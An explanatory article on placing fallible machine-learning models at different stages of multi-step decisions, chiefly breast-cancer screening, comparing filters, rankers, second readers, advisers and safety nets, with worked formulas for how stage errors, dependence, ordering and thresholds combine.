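# Where to Place a Fallible Model in a Multi-Stage Decision Process

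## Decision stages, kinds of error and the places a model can take

Many consequential decisions pass through several steps. An employer screens applications, shortlists some applicants and interviews a few of them; a hospital triages patients, examines them and treats those who need it. A stage is any step at which a person or software passes a case on, stops it or judges it. Organisations now use machine-learning models at many stages, and the models make mistakes. How much these mistakes matter depends partly on how often the model errs and partly on the stage at which it is used, because later stages can correct some errors but not others.

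Breast screening is a convenient example to follow from beginning to end. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), English services screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, double reading, step by step. Two readers each examine a woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If both decide against it, nothing more happens until her next invitation, normally three years later. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a further human judgement settles it. If both want to recall her, some centres do so at once and others arbitrate first. If she is recalled, further tests, including a biopsy where necessary, establish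 whether she has cancer.

Suppose a screening service buys a model that gives every mammogram a suspicion score. The service could run the model before any reader opens the images and send home every woman with a low score, or use it in place of the second reader. It could also use the same software to display marks on the image while a reader works, or run it last, over the mammograms that both readers have passed. EDITH, a British randomised trial with a planned 660,000 women, compares ordinary double reading with two alternatives, one in which the model replaces the second reader and one in which it scores the images before anyone reads them. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), each centre receives one model and follows all three procedures on different clinic days, so the same staff work with the same software at different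 stages.

### The basic measures of error

A positive case is one that truly has what the process looks for, such as a patient who has cancer or an applicant who can do the job. This definition has to stay the same at every stage, which can be hard. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who has the skills for a job but a bad CV, because nobody ever showed them how to write one. Rejecting this applicant is correct if the stage is judged only on finding good CVs, but it is an error for the process as a whole, which is meant to find people who can do the job.

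A false positive is a negative case that a stage flags, and a false negative is a positive case that it misses. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a stage, or the whole process, correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly identifies. The probability that a woman has cancer when the model flags her mammogram is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Sensitivity and specificity aren't enough to calculate it, because it also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of positive cases among all those that reach the stage. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at two levels of prevalence.

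| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases, flagged (true positives) | 90 | 2,700 |
| Positive cases, not flagged (false negatives) | 10 | 300 |
| Negative cases, flagged (false positives) | 990 | 700 |
| Negative cases, not flagged (true negatives) | 8,910 | 6,300 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 1,080 = 8.3% | 2,700 of 3,400 = 79.4% |
| False omission rate | 10 of 8,920 = 0.11% | 300 of 6,600 = 4.5% |

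The model is equally accurate in both columns. At 1% prevalence eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms, simply because there are 99 negative cases for every positive one and a tenth of them is a large number. At 30% four flags in five are right. The false omission rate, the share of positive cases among those that the stage has rejected, moves the other way: a rejection is about forty times as likely to be wrong at 30% as at 1%. (The negative predictive value is 100% minus this rate.) As a formula:

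positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The 1% column is close to the cancer rate in real breast screening. In the 306,839 mammograms that Oberije and colleagues analysed, readers had found 2,592 cancers. Doctors diagnosed another 377, called interval cancers, after a negative screen and before the next one was due. The total is just under 1% of the mammograms.

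Prevalence also changes from one stage to the next, so the mix of cases a model receives depends on where it is placed. In the same data, 18.6% of the women whom readers recalled had cancer, but cancer is very rare among the women whom readers pass. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, an evaluation in Aberdeen that ran a model over mammograms from 10,889 women. The model found 11 further cancers among the roughly 10,400 women whom double reading had not recalled, or about 1 per 1,000. With a prevalence of 0.1% and the 90% figures from the table, the formula gives a predictive value of 0.9%. The Aberdeen model flagged 1,345 of these women to find the 11 cancers, which gives a predictive value of 0.8%. The two values are close partly by luck, since a model's sensitivity to cancers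 that two people have already missed may differ from its sensitivity to cancers in general.

Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the process treats a case differently. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. In the study by De Vries and colleagues, a stricter threshold would have flagged 896 women instead of 1,345, and 10 of the 11 cancers would still have been found. Deciding whether 449 fewer reviews are worth one later diagnosis requires weighing the burden of the reviews against the harm of the delay, which accuracy figures don't measure.

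### The places a model can take

Medicine has older terms for the position of a test. In *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for designing studies of diagnostic accuracy, a triage test comes before the existing tests and determines who undergoes them, an add-on test comes after them, and a replacement test takes the place of one of them. These terms describe the order of events but not whether a person sees the model's output or whether anyone can overrule it, which matter as much as the order when the model is fallible.

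A filter is an early stage whose rejections are final. In Bower and colleagues' formal definition, a case receives the last stage's decision only if every earlier stage has given it a 1, and otherwise the result is "FAIL". In their hiring example, 100 people apply, 20 get an interview and 2 get the job. If a model picks the 20, no recruiter sees the other 80, so even the best interviewer cannot hire any of them. False positives matter less, because people examine everything that gets through. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies of models in screening programmes, and the filters among them removed between about 20% and 70% of mammograms. If a woman with cancer is among those filtered out, the error can be corrected only outside the reading process, when she notices a symptom or attends her next screen.

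Some filters also decide the highest-scoring cases. In a Danish simulation covered by the review, mammograms scoring below 5 out of 10 were classed as normal, those scoring above 9.989 led straight to recall, and two radiologists read only the rest. If the model recalls a healthy woman, doctors can still discover the mistake when they examine her, but nobody checks a cancer case that it classes as normal. When acceptance is the last step, as when a lender pays out automatically on a high score, no later check can catch a wrong acceptance either. A milder design escalates cases without deciding them. In EDITH's triage arm, at least one person looks at every mammogram. The score determines whether one expert or two read the images, and a very high score always sends them to arbitration.

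A ranker changes only the order in which people read. The US medical device rules in the eCFR describe radiology software that notifies clinicians of urgent images but "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The clinician who reads the image can correct any error, and the harm from a low rank is delay. This holds only if somebody reads the whole queue. If a recruiter stops after the first fifty applications, the ranker becomes a filter whose threshold nobody chose.

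A model can also act as an independent second judge. A person assesses every case, the model scores it separately, and another person steps in when they disagree. Oberije and colleagues tested two versions of this in breast screening. In one, the model's output replaced the second reading whenever it agreed with the first reader, whether for or against recall. In the other, it did so only when both were against recall. Every woman still has one human reader but may lose the second, and if the first reader and the model both miss a cancer, she is not recalled.

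A model used as an adviser leaves the decision with a person who sees every case and can overrule the model on any of them. Under American rules, detection software is not meant to replace the clinician's complete review. The person can see the model's answer together with the case, or only after forming a judgement of their own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these workflows AI-first and human-first. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 studies of people deciding with a model's help, found 131 distinct sequences of interaction, of which 67 followed the first order and 28 the second. The person formally has the same power to correct the model in both, but only the human-first order leaves a record of what the person thought unaided, which makes it possible to tell whether the advice improved the decision or made it worse.

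The last place for a model is as a safety net, sending some of the cases people have rejected back for another look. In Aberdeen both readers, and an arbiter if they disagreed, finished their work without seeing the model's output. If they had decided against recall but the model's score was above the threshold, the case went to two or three senior readers, who saw the regions the model had marked. They recalled 55 of the 1,345 women. A false alarm from the model led to a second look, and 63% of these looks took half a minute or less. Rejected cases that the model does not flag stay rejected, though at least one person has seen each of them. Because a safety net can only add recalls, it may raise the sensitivity of the whole process but can never raise its specificity.

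### What the position changes

Position affects four things: the combined error rates, the human workload, the human judgement itself, and which outcomes anyone ever records.

The errors of a whole process depend on the rule used to combine its stages. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a paper on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, distinguishes an "OR" rule, under which one positive result is enough, from an "AND" rule, under which every result must be positive. The OR rule tends to catch more positive cases but raise more false alarms, and the AND rule tends to do the reverse. The exact formulas also have to allow for errors that two stages make on the same cases. GEMINI illustrates the size of the effect with a single model. When the model was used as a safety net, it added 11 cancers to the 106 that double reading had found, and recalls rose by 11.3%. In a simulation that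 used the model as second reader wherever it and the first reader both decided against recall, the process found the same 106 cancers and recalls fell by 12.2%, because the second human reader could no longer raise a false alarm on those cases. The two uses had different thresholds, so position does not explain all of the difference in recalls, but it does explain the direction, since a safety net cannot lower recalls at any threshold.

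Workload also moved in opposite directions. De Vries and colleagues found that the safety net increased the number of human readings by 6%, while the simulated second reader reduced it by 37%. Reducing work at one stage can increase it at another. In two of the large simulations reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues, replacing the second reader with a model halved the initial readings but increased arbitrations by 270% and 305%. The 305% increase amounts to about 15 extra arbitrations per 100 women, compared with 100 second readings saved, so most of the saving would remain even if an arbitration took twice as long as a reading.

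A filter can increase the number of positive cases found when the later stage is short of capacity, as Bouttell and Hawkins (2021) showed with a simple model in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a clinic can examine only 100. If it picks them at random, it will find about 10 of the sick. A filter with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity wrongly rejects 10 sick patients, but half of the 180 it flags are ill, so the clinic will find about 50 if it picks its 100 at random from those.

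Such calculations assume that people judge cases the same way wherever the model is placed, but its placement can change their judgements. A reader who sees the model's answer first may drift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reader who receives only the suspicious half of the mammograms sees a higher proportion of cancers and has fewer images to read, and either change may affect their judgement. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assume changes in workload do not affect readers' performance. Their live safety net avoided part of the problem by withholding the model's output until double reading was over. In EDITH's triage arm, the experts know the model's result when they read, so the trial will measure the model and its influence on them together.

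A model's position also determines what can later be learned about the errors. A woman who is not recalled has no biopsy, and an applicant whom a filter rejects never does the job, so the true outcome is recorded mainly for the cases that got through. Researchers call such data selectively labelled. Cancer registries partly fill this gap for screening, because many missed cancers eventually appear in them, but only 7 of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed had linked women with negative screens to a registry. The Aberdeen team did not yet have three years of follow-up, so it could not give the true sensitivity of either its readers or its model. EDITH will follow its participants for four years after their screening episode closes. Employers have no equivalent record of rejected applicants who would have done the job well.

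## How errors combine when one stage follows another

An invented example shows how much the results of a process depend on the AND and OR rules and on errors that two stages share. A screening service receives 10,000 mammograms, 100 of them from women who have cancer. Its human reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, so the reader working alone finds 85 cancers and recalls 495 healthy women (5% of 9,900). The service also has a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Working alone, the model would find 90 cancers, five more than the reader, but it would flag 1,980 healthy women, four times as many as the reader recalls.

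### Both, either, or an arbiter

Suppose for now that the errors are independent, so that a cancer the model has missed is no harder for the reader to detect than any other cancer. The probabilities then multiply.

If the service uses the model as a filter, it recalls a woman only when the model flags her mammogram and the reader agrees. The model passes on 90 of the 100 cancers and the reader recognises 85% of those, which makes 76.5. (The half is an average over many such batches.) The model also passes on 1,980 healthy women, and the reader wrongly recalls 5% of them, or 99. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the general formulas for this AND rule. With the subscripts standing for the two stages, they are:

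sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

The reader now opens 2,070 mammograms instead of 10,000, and the share of recalled women who have cancer rises from 15% to 44%. But the service misses 8.5 cancers that the reader would have found unaided.

Under the OR rule a cancer escapes only if both stages miss it, and a healthy woman avoids a recall only if both clear her, so the two formulas change places:

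sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sensitivity₁) × (1 − sensitivity₂)

specificity = specificity₁ × specificity₂

In the example, this finds 98.5 cancers and raises 2,376 false alarms, nearly five times as many as the reader raises alone. Few services would accept that, so a safety net's flags usually go to another person first.

When the model is used as a safety net, the reader first examines all 10,000 mammograms and clears 15 cancers and 9,405 healthy women. The model then flags 13.5 of these cancers and 1,881 of these healthy women, so about 1,895 mammograms go to a reviewer. If the reviewer is as accurate as the reader, the review finds another 11.5 cancers and adds 94 false alarms. In total, the process finds about 96.5 cancers and produces 589 false alarms, with 1,895 extra readings.

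A safety net reopens a disagreement only when the reader has rejected a case that the model flags. Full arbitration also reopens the cases that the reader wants to recall and the model does not flag. There are about 400 of these, and only 8.5 are cancers. An arbiter as accurate as the reader correctly clears 376 of the healthy women among them and wrongly clears 1.3 of the cancers, so arbitrating every disagreement finds 95.2 cancers with 213 false alarms. In general:

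sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + arbiter's sensitivity × [sensitivity₁ × (1 − sensitivity₂) + (1 − sensitivity₁) × sensitivity₂]

The part in square brackets is the share of positive cases on which the two stages disagree. The formula for specificity is the same, with specificities in place of sensitivities. The procedure would become the AND rule if the arbiter always said no, and the OR rule if the arbiter always said yes.

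| Arrangement (independent errors) | Cancers found, of 100 | False alarms | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 85 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Model filter, then reader | 76.5 | 99 | 2,070 |
| Recall if either flags | 98.5 | 2,376 | 10,000 |
| Reader, then model as safety net, then reviewer | 96.5 | 589 | 11,895 |
| Reader and model, with every disagreement arbitrated | 95.2 | 213 | 12,299 |

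Böttcher and colleagues note that with only two yes-or-no judgements to combine, the efficient choices are the AND rule, the OR rule and one of the two judgements alone. Switching between these raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, or the reverse. A third judgement makes it possible to improve both, and in the table full arbitration has higher sensitivity and specificity than the reader. The figures probably overstate how well arbitration performs. The arbiter sees only disputed cases, which are likely to be harder than average, but the calculation uses the same 85% and 95% for them as for any others.

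### Why the order of two stages can drop out

If the reader goes first and both must still flag a case, the reader sends 85 cancers and 495 healthy women to the model. The model flags 90% of those cancers and 20% of those healthy women, which leaves 76.5 cancers and 99 healthy women, the same as when the model went first.

The result holds even when the errors are not independent, provided each stage would give each case the same answer in either position. The service recalls the women whom both the reader and the model would flag, and that group is the same whichever goes first. Order makes no difference under the OR rule either.

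Under that condition, order still changes the amount of work. The reader opens 2,070 mammograms if the model goes first, but all 10,000 if the reader goes first, in which case the model runs on only 580. In the same comparison for medical tests, Böttcher and colleagues find that giving everyone both tests is as accurate as giving the second test only when the first doesn't decide the outcome, but uses more tests.

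Two common rules for ordering filters are to put the cheapest first or to put the one that rejects most first. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (2026) points out that both can be wrong, because the first ignores how much each filter rejects and the second ignores cost. With two stages, the total cost is the price of running the first stage on every case plus the price of running the second on the cases that the first passes on. Comparing this total for the two possible orders shows that the stage with the lower cost per rejected case should go first. In the example, the reader rejects 94% of all mammograms and the model 79%, so the second rule would put the reader first. Yet putting the model first is cheaper whenever running it costs less than about 84% as much as a human reading.

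Order can also affect the reader's judgements, since a reader placed after the model sees a cancer in about one of every 23 mammograms instead of one in 100. It also affects the records. When the reader goes first, the 8.5 cancers that the model then rejects all have a recorded human recommendation to recall, so somebody could notice the disagreement.

### When both stages miss the same cases

Assuming that stages err independently is convenient, and Böttcher and colleagues say the assumption is popular partly because test manufacturers do not usually report how their tests depend on one another. It is rarely plausible when two stages look at the same image, because a small, faint tumour is hard for people to see and may well be hard for software to detect.

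Without the assumption, the two sensitivities determine only a range for the joint result. Of the 100 cancers, the reader misses 15 and the model misses 10. If they miss none of the same cancers, the process loses 25 and finds 75. If the reader also misses all 10 that the model misses, the process loses only 15 and finds 85. The joint sensitivity of the AND rule must therefore lie between 75% and 85%. In general, it is at least sensitivity₁ + sensitivity₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two sensitivities. These limits are called the Boole–Fréchet bounds.

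Independence, at 76.5%, is close to the lower limit. A filter can hardly do worse than the multiplication suggests, but it can do a good deal better. The usual way to write this is to add a covariance, a number that measures how far the two stages' answers go together among the positive cases. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, uses the formula:

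joint sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + covariance

Here the covariance can be at most 0.085, the gap between 76.5% and 85%. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* simulates moderate dependence by setting the covariance halfway between zero and the maximum possible covariance. The next table follows the same rule, including for the healthy women, and assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of everyone else's.

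| | Independent errors | Moderate dependence | Greatest dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then reader: cancers found | 76.5 | 80.8 | 85 |
| Filter, then reader: false alarms | 99 | 297 | 495 |
| Safety net: cancers the model flags among the reader's 15 misses | 13.5 | 9.3 | 5 |
| Safety net: cancers found in all | 96.5 | 92.9 | 89.3 |
| Safety net: false alarms | 589 | 579 | 569 |

As the filter's errors become more dependent on the reader's, the filter loses fewer cancers that the reader would have caught, because more of the cancers it rejects are ones the reader would have missed anyway. At the greatest dependence, it loses none of them, and the combined result is the same as the reader's alone, with 85 cancers found and 495 false alarms, but with a fifth of the reading. The same overlap makes a safety net less effective, since its purpose is to find what the reader missed.

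*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the mechanism as a change in the second stage's sensitivity, which rises among cases the first stage flagged and falls among cases it rejected.

In the extreme case, the reader recognises 94% of the cancers the model passes on, while the model flags only a third of the cancers the reader missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* would suggest this pattern.

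Even the table overstates the benefit of the safety net, because the reviewer can miss cancers too. Suppose that 80 of the 100 cancers are plain and 20 are subtle. The reader finds 78 of the plain ones and 7 of the subtle ones, while the model finds all 80 plain ones and 10 subtle ones. Their overall sensitivities are still 85% and 90%, and their errors are independent within each group. If the model filters cases before the reader sees them, the two together now find 81.5 cancers. If the model is used as a safety net after the reader, it flags 8.5 of the reader's 15 misses, but 6.5 of these are subtle, and a reviewer with the reader's skills recognises only 35% of subtle cancers. The review therefore adds about 4 cancers, compared with 11.5 if errors were independent across all 100.

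Errors in real data can be just as far from independent. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, examined patients who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test was positive for 9 of the 10 patients with cancer. If the errors were independent, referring anyone with at least one positive test should have raised sensitivity to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. With only ten cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%. The 1,299 patients without cancer give firmer evidence: 63 tested positive both times, when about 11 would be expected if the errors were independent. Repeating the same test is an extreme case, and a model and a radiologist may share fewer errors.

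### Harder errors behind a stricter threshold

Dependence can also change with the model's threshold. In face recognition, for example, software declares a match between two photographs if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and a person then checks the match. This is the AND rule, because a false match gets through only if both the software and the person accept it.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people catch false matches. For each of four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy, they found the thresholds at which it wrongly matches 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs of different people. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands, from the loosest security setting to the strictest. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged twelve pairs from one algorithm: three false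 matches from each band and three true matches. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's output, so it could not have swayed them.

They accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, so the share they caught fell from about 91% to 79%. By the paper's own figures, misses more than doubled, although its discussion says that detection rates "dropped by more than half". Most of the decline in detection came between the middle and strictest bands. Detection probably fell because a strict threshold removes the false matches that are easy to tell apart and leaves pairs who look alike.

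A strict setting is still safer overall. Among a million pairs of different people, the software wrongly matches 1,000 at the loosest threshold, and reviewers who miss 8.5% or more of these errors would let at least 85 through. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the software wrongly matches only 10, and reviewers who miss 21% would let about two through. However, a human error rate measured at one threshold can't simply be multiplied by the number of false matches at another. Using the 8.5% rate at the stricter threshold would have predicted fewer than one missed error.

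In the strictest band, volunteers accepted false matches from two of the four algorithms significantly more often than from the other two, although all four had been set to the same error rate. A buyer who compares models only by their own accuracy would miss this difference. The size of the effect in daily use is uncertain, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs in each band and used photographs of uniformly high quality. The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true matches, but these were deliberately difficult, and the test may have encouraged the answer "different" because nine of the twelve pairs showed different people.

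### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists studied the choice between the AND and OR rules long before it arose for machine-learning models. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) uses it to compare centralised and decentralised economies. In the paper, decision makers judge good and bad projects, and each accepts a given project with probability p, which is higher for good projects.

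In a hierarchy, two bureaus must approve a project in turn, so it goes ahead with probability p². In a polyarchy, such as a market with two firms, a project that one firm turns down can still go to the other, so it goes ahead with probability p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². This is higher by 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless the judge is certain to accept or certain to reject. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Two readers from the running example would find 72 cancers with 25 false alarms as a hierarchy, and 98 cancers with 965 false alarms as a polyarchy.

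Which is better depends on the cases that divide the judges. As Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, observe, both systems accept a project that two judges would approve and reject one that both would turn down. They differ only over split decisions, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. So the polyarchy does better if split decisions are worth accepting on average. Write p₁ for the chance that a judge accepts a good project and p₂ for the chance that a judge accepts a bad one. The condition is then:

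share of good projects × gain from each × p₁(1 − p₁) > share of bad projects × loss from each × p₂(1 − p₂)

If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, this reduces to p₁ + p₂ < 1, so the polyarchy is better when judges are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The reader in the example meets this condition, with 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90. But cancers are rare, so two such readers would disagree on 25.5 cancers and 940.5 healthy women. The OR rule is then better only if finding one more cancer is worth at least 37 false alarms. In general, the case for a polyarchy over a hierarchy is stronger when positive cases are common, misses are more harmful relative to false alarms, and judges are strict but can still tell good cases from bad.

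A larger organisation can combine the two. Suppose two pairs of readers examine every mammogram. Each pair recalls a woman only if both its members agree, and a recall from either pair is enough. If all errors are independent, this finds 92 cancers with 49 false alarms, which is better than a single reader on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would produce perfect decisions from any judges who do better than chance, and conclude that only the cost prevents this.

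The conclusion depends heavily on the readers' errors being independent. With 80 obvious cancers and 20 subtle ones, the same four readers find 84, one fewer than a single reader does, because a pair that must agree to recall a patient rarely does so for a subtle cancer. A different arrangement could catch these cancers, but no arrangement of similar readers helps with a harmless shadow that nearly all of them mistake for a tumour.

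A committee offers a compromise between the two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse groups in which a minimum number of members must approve a project. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one and unscreened projects have zero value on average. If unscreened projects have negative value on average and members are more likely to accept a bad one than to reject a good one, the committee should require more than a simple majority. Sending every disagreement between a reader and a model to an arbitrator is also majority rule, since a third vote is needed only when the first two differ.

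### When the last stage can overrule the others

In the arrangements so far, each stage casts a vote and a fixed rule counts the votes. In many organisations, each stage instead receives a provisional decision and can change it. A loan officer may overturn a credit model's verdict in either direction, and a manager may then overturn the officer's. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, an article in Management Science, studies how to order such layers when each can correct existing errors but may also add new ones. He uses a single measure of quality, a layer's ability to correct errors relative to the new errors it makes, and finds that the layer with the highest quality should come last.

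In a simplified example, two layers review 10,000 provisional decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Layer A corrects 80% of the errors it receives but introduces errors into 4% of the correct decisions, a ratio of 20 between the two rates. Layer B corrects 50% of errors and introduces them into 1% of correct decisions, a ratio of 50. If A goes first, it leaves 560 errors, and 374 remain after B. If B goes first, it leaves 590, and 494 remain after A. B should go last, although it corrects a smaller share of errors, because it can then repair some of the errors A introduces, and no later layer can repair those introduced by the last.

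In the better order, A removes 440 errors and B only 186. This matches Zhong's finding that the final layer may not reduce errors the most, so an organisation can't choose its last layer by counting the mistakes each layer corrects. *Optimal Integration* adds that when effort is costly, early layers should put in less effort and concentrate on correcting errors, while later layers should take more care to avoid making new ones. Zhong also argues that generative AI is more likely than earlier technology to belong in the final layer, which would save human effort but leave any fabricated content uncorrected. These results come from a theoretical model, and whether they hold for a particular AI system depends on its measured rates of corrected and new errors.

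Order affects the final errors in Zhong's model but not under the AND rule discussed earlier, because the stages have different powers. Under the AND rule, a rejection at any stage is final, so it doesn't matter which stage makes it. In Zhong's model, the last layer can reverse any earlier decision, so its own errors count for more.

When the first stage is a filter, the reader after it can reverse only its false positives. In the running example, the model rejects 7,930 mammograms, including those of 10 women with cancer. Even a perfect reader would therefore find only 90 cancers, though it would eliminate all false alarms. Zhong's advice about effort changes accordingly. Later stages can no longer correct the first stage's wrong rejections, so deciding whom to reject needs special care. No later stage can raise the sensitivity of the process above that of the filter.

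## Using the model first: rejecting, splitting or ranking cases

A filter's threshold determines both how much reading it saves and how many positive cases nobody will look at. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) measure this trade-off in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, using 114,229 screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, which radiologists had read in the ordinary way between 2006 and 2023. They scored the images with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the following year. Doctors diagnosed cancer within 12 months after 864 of these examinations (0.76%). Radiologists had recalled the woman in 716 of those cases and missed the other 148.

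### What a threshold saves and costs

The framework has four measures. The caseload reduction rate is the share of examinations that the model removes before a radiologist sees them. The gross false omission rate is the ordinary false omission rate, the share of those removed examinations in which cancer was present. Radiologists would have missed some of those cancers anyway, so the net false omission rate counts only the ones they had caught. The adjusted net false omission rate starts from the net count and subtracts any cancers that radiologists used to miss but might find with fewer mammograms to read. All three false omission rates have the same denominator, the number of examinations removed.

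Bernstein and colleagues concentrate on thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20 but publish counts for many others, including 0.03.

| Remove examinations scoring at or below | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations removed | 24,046 | 41,127 | 85,220 |
| Caseload reduction rate | 21% | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among them | 17 | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | 11 | 30 | 141 |
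| Gross false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Healthy women radiologists had recalled | 1,345 | 2,444 | 5,803 |

A false omission rate of 0.26% looks small mainly because cancer is rare. If radiologists read the remaining mammograms as before, the filter would lower the sensitivity of the whole process from 83% to 79% at a threshold of 0.05, and to 67% at 0.20.

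The higher threshold comes from Youden's index, a common rule that picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In this sample, one percentage point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers, while one percentage point of specificity is about 1,130 healthy women. The index therefore gives missing one cancer the same weight as having radiologists read 131 normal mammograms. A service might accept that trade-off, but it should do so deliberately. The index also doesn't account for whether a radiologist would have caught the cancer. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (2025) discusses an alternative for mammography, net benefit, which puts an explicit weight on each kind of error.

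Averages can also make a high threshold look better than it is. Going from no filter to a threshold of 0.05 saves about 1,370 readings for each caught cancer lost. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 saves another 44,093 readings but loses another 111 caught cancers, or only about 400 readings for each. A service deciding whether to raise its threshold needs the second figure, because the average over all removed examinations includes the very safe ones with the lowest scores.

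The last row of the table shows a benefit that the paper plays down. A filter set at 0.05 would have spared 2,444 of the 9,176 healthy women whom radiologists recalled, or about 81 for each cancer that radiologists had caught and the filter would have missed. The paper treats false positives as roughly constant because about 98% to 99% of the examinations left for radiologists are cancer-free at either threshold, but that percentage is a poor guide to how many healthy women are recalled.

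### Whether a threshold of 0.05 adds no missed cancers

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a threshold of 0.05 would cut the caseload by 36% without increasing the number of missed cancers. The filter would miss 30 cancers that radiologists had caught, but the remaining examinations include 129 cancers that radiologists originally missed. The estimate assumes that radiologists would find 30% of those 129, or about 39, if they had fewer examinations to read, which would more than offset the 30 lost.

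The paper calls the 30% illustrative and says the true figure is unknown. It also gives results for 10%, 50% and 70%. The next table shows how much the results depend on this figure. Negative numbers mean that the process misses fewer cancers than before.

| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Threshold 0.03 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +11 | +30 | +141 |
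| 10% | −3 | +17 | +134 |
| 30% | −32 | −9 | +121 |
| All | −131 | −99 | +75 |

If radiologists improve by only 10%, they find 13 more cancers, and the process misses 17 more than it did without the filter. At this threshold, they must improve by 23% for the process to break even on missed cancers. A service that expected an improvement of only 10% could avoid added misses by setting the threshold at 0.03, but it would save 21% of the reading instead of 36%. At thresholds of about 0.12 and above, even perfect reading of the remaining mammograms could not make up the loss, because the filter removes more cancers that radiologists would have caught than there are previously missed ones left to find.

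Some evidence suggests that radiologists find more cancers when cancers are more common among the cases they read. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave three radiologists 758 old Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. In ordinary screening, the original readers had recalled 61% of the women with cancer. The study's radiologists, working without a model, recalled 81%, so they missed about half as many.

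This supports the direction of the 30% assumption much better than its size. In San Francisco, a threshold of 0.05 would raise the share of cancers in the radiologists' list from 0.76% to 1.1%, far below 50%. The Swedish radiologists' extra detections also came with more false alarms, which lowered their specificity from 98% to 67%. If the San Francisco radiologists became more willing to recall in the same way, a fall of 3.4 percentage points in specificity would add back as many false recalls as the filter had avoided.

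The estimate also comes from only one centre, and a count as small as 30 could easily have been 20 or 40 by chance. It excludes cancers diagnosed more than a year after screening. Bernstein and colleagues recommend that radiologists read the same mammograms without a filter and then with filters at several thresholds, which would replace the assumed percentage with a measured one. Live trials have also begun to test automatic rejection. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026) that one trial left about two thirds of mammograms unread and found 15% more cancers, but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

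### Settling both ends and referring the middle

A design with two thresholds, such as the one in the Danish simulation described earlier, also lets the model accept the highest-scoring cases, so people judge only the cases in between. The model can then make up for some of the positive cases it wrongly rejects by accepting others that a person would have missed.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call this decision referral. They trained a model on German screening mammograms and tried different pairs of thresholds on a separate set. For each pair, they used the model's answers for scores outside the thresholds and the radiologists' recorded answers for scores between them, then calculated the combined sensitivity and specificity. They chose a pair that raised sensitivity as far as possible without lowering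 specificity, and tested it on 82,851 mammograms from two screening sites that the model had never seen.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model at both ends, radiologist in the middle | 89.8% | 94.4% |

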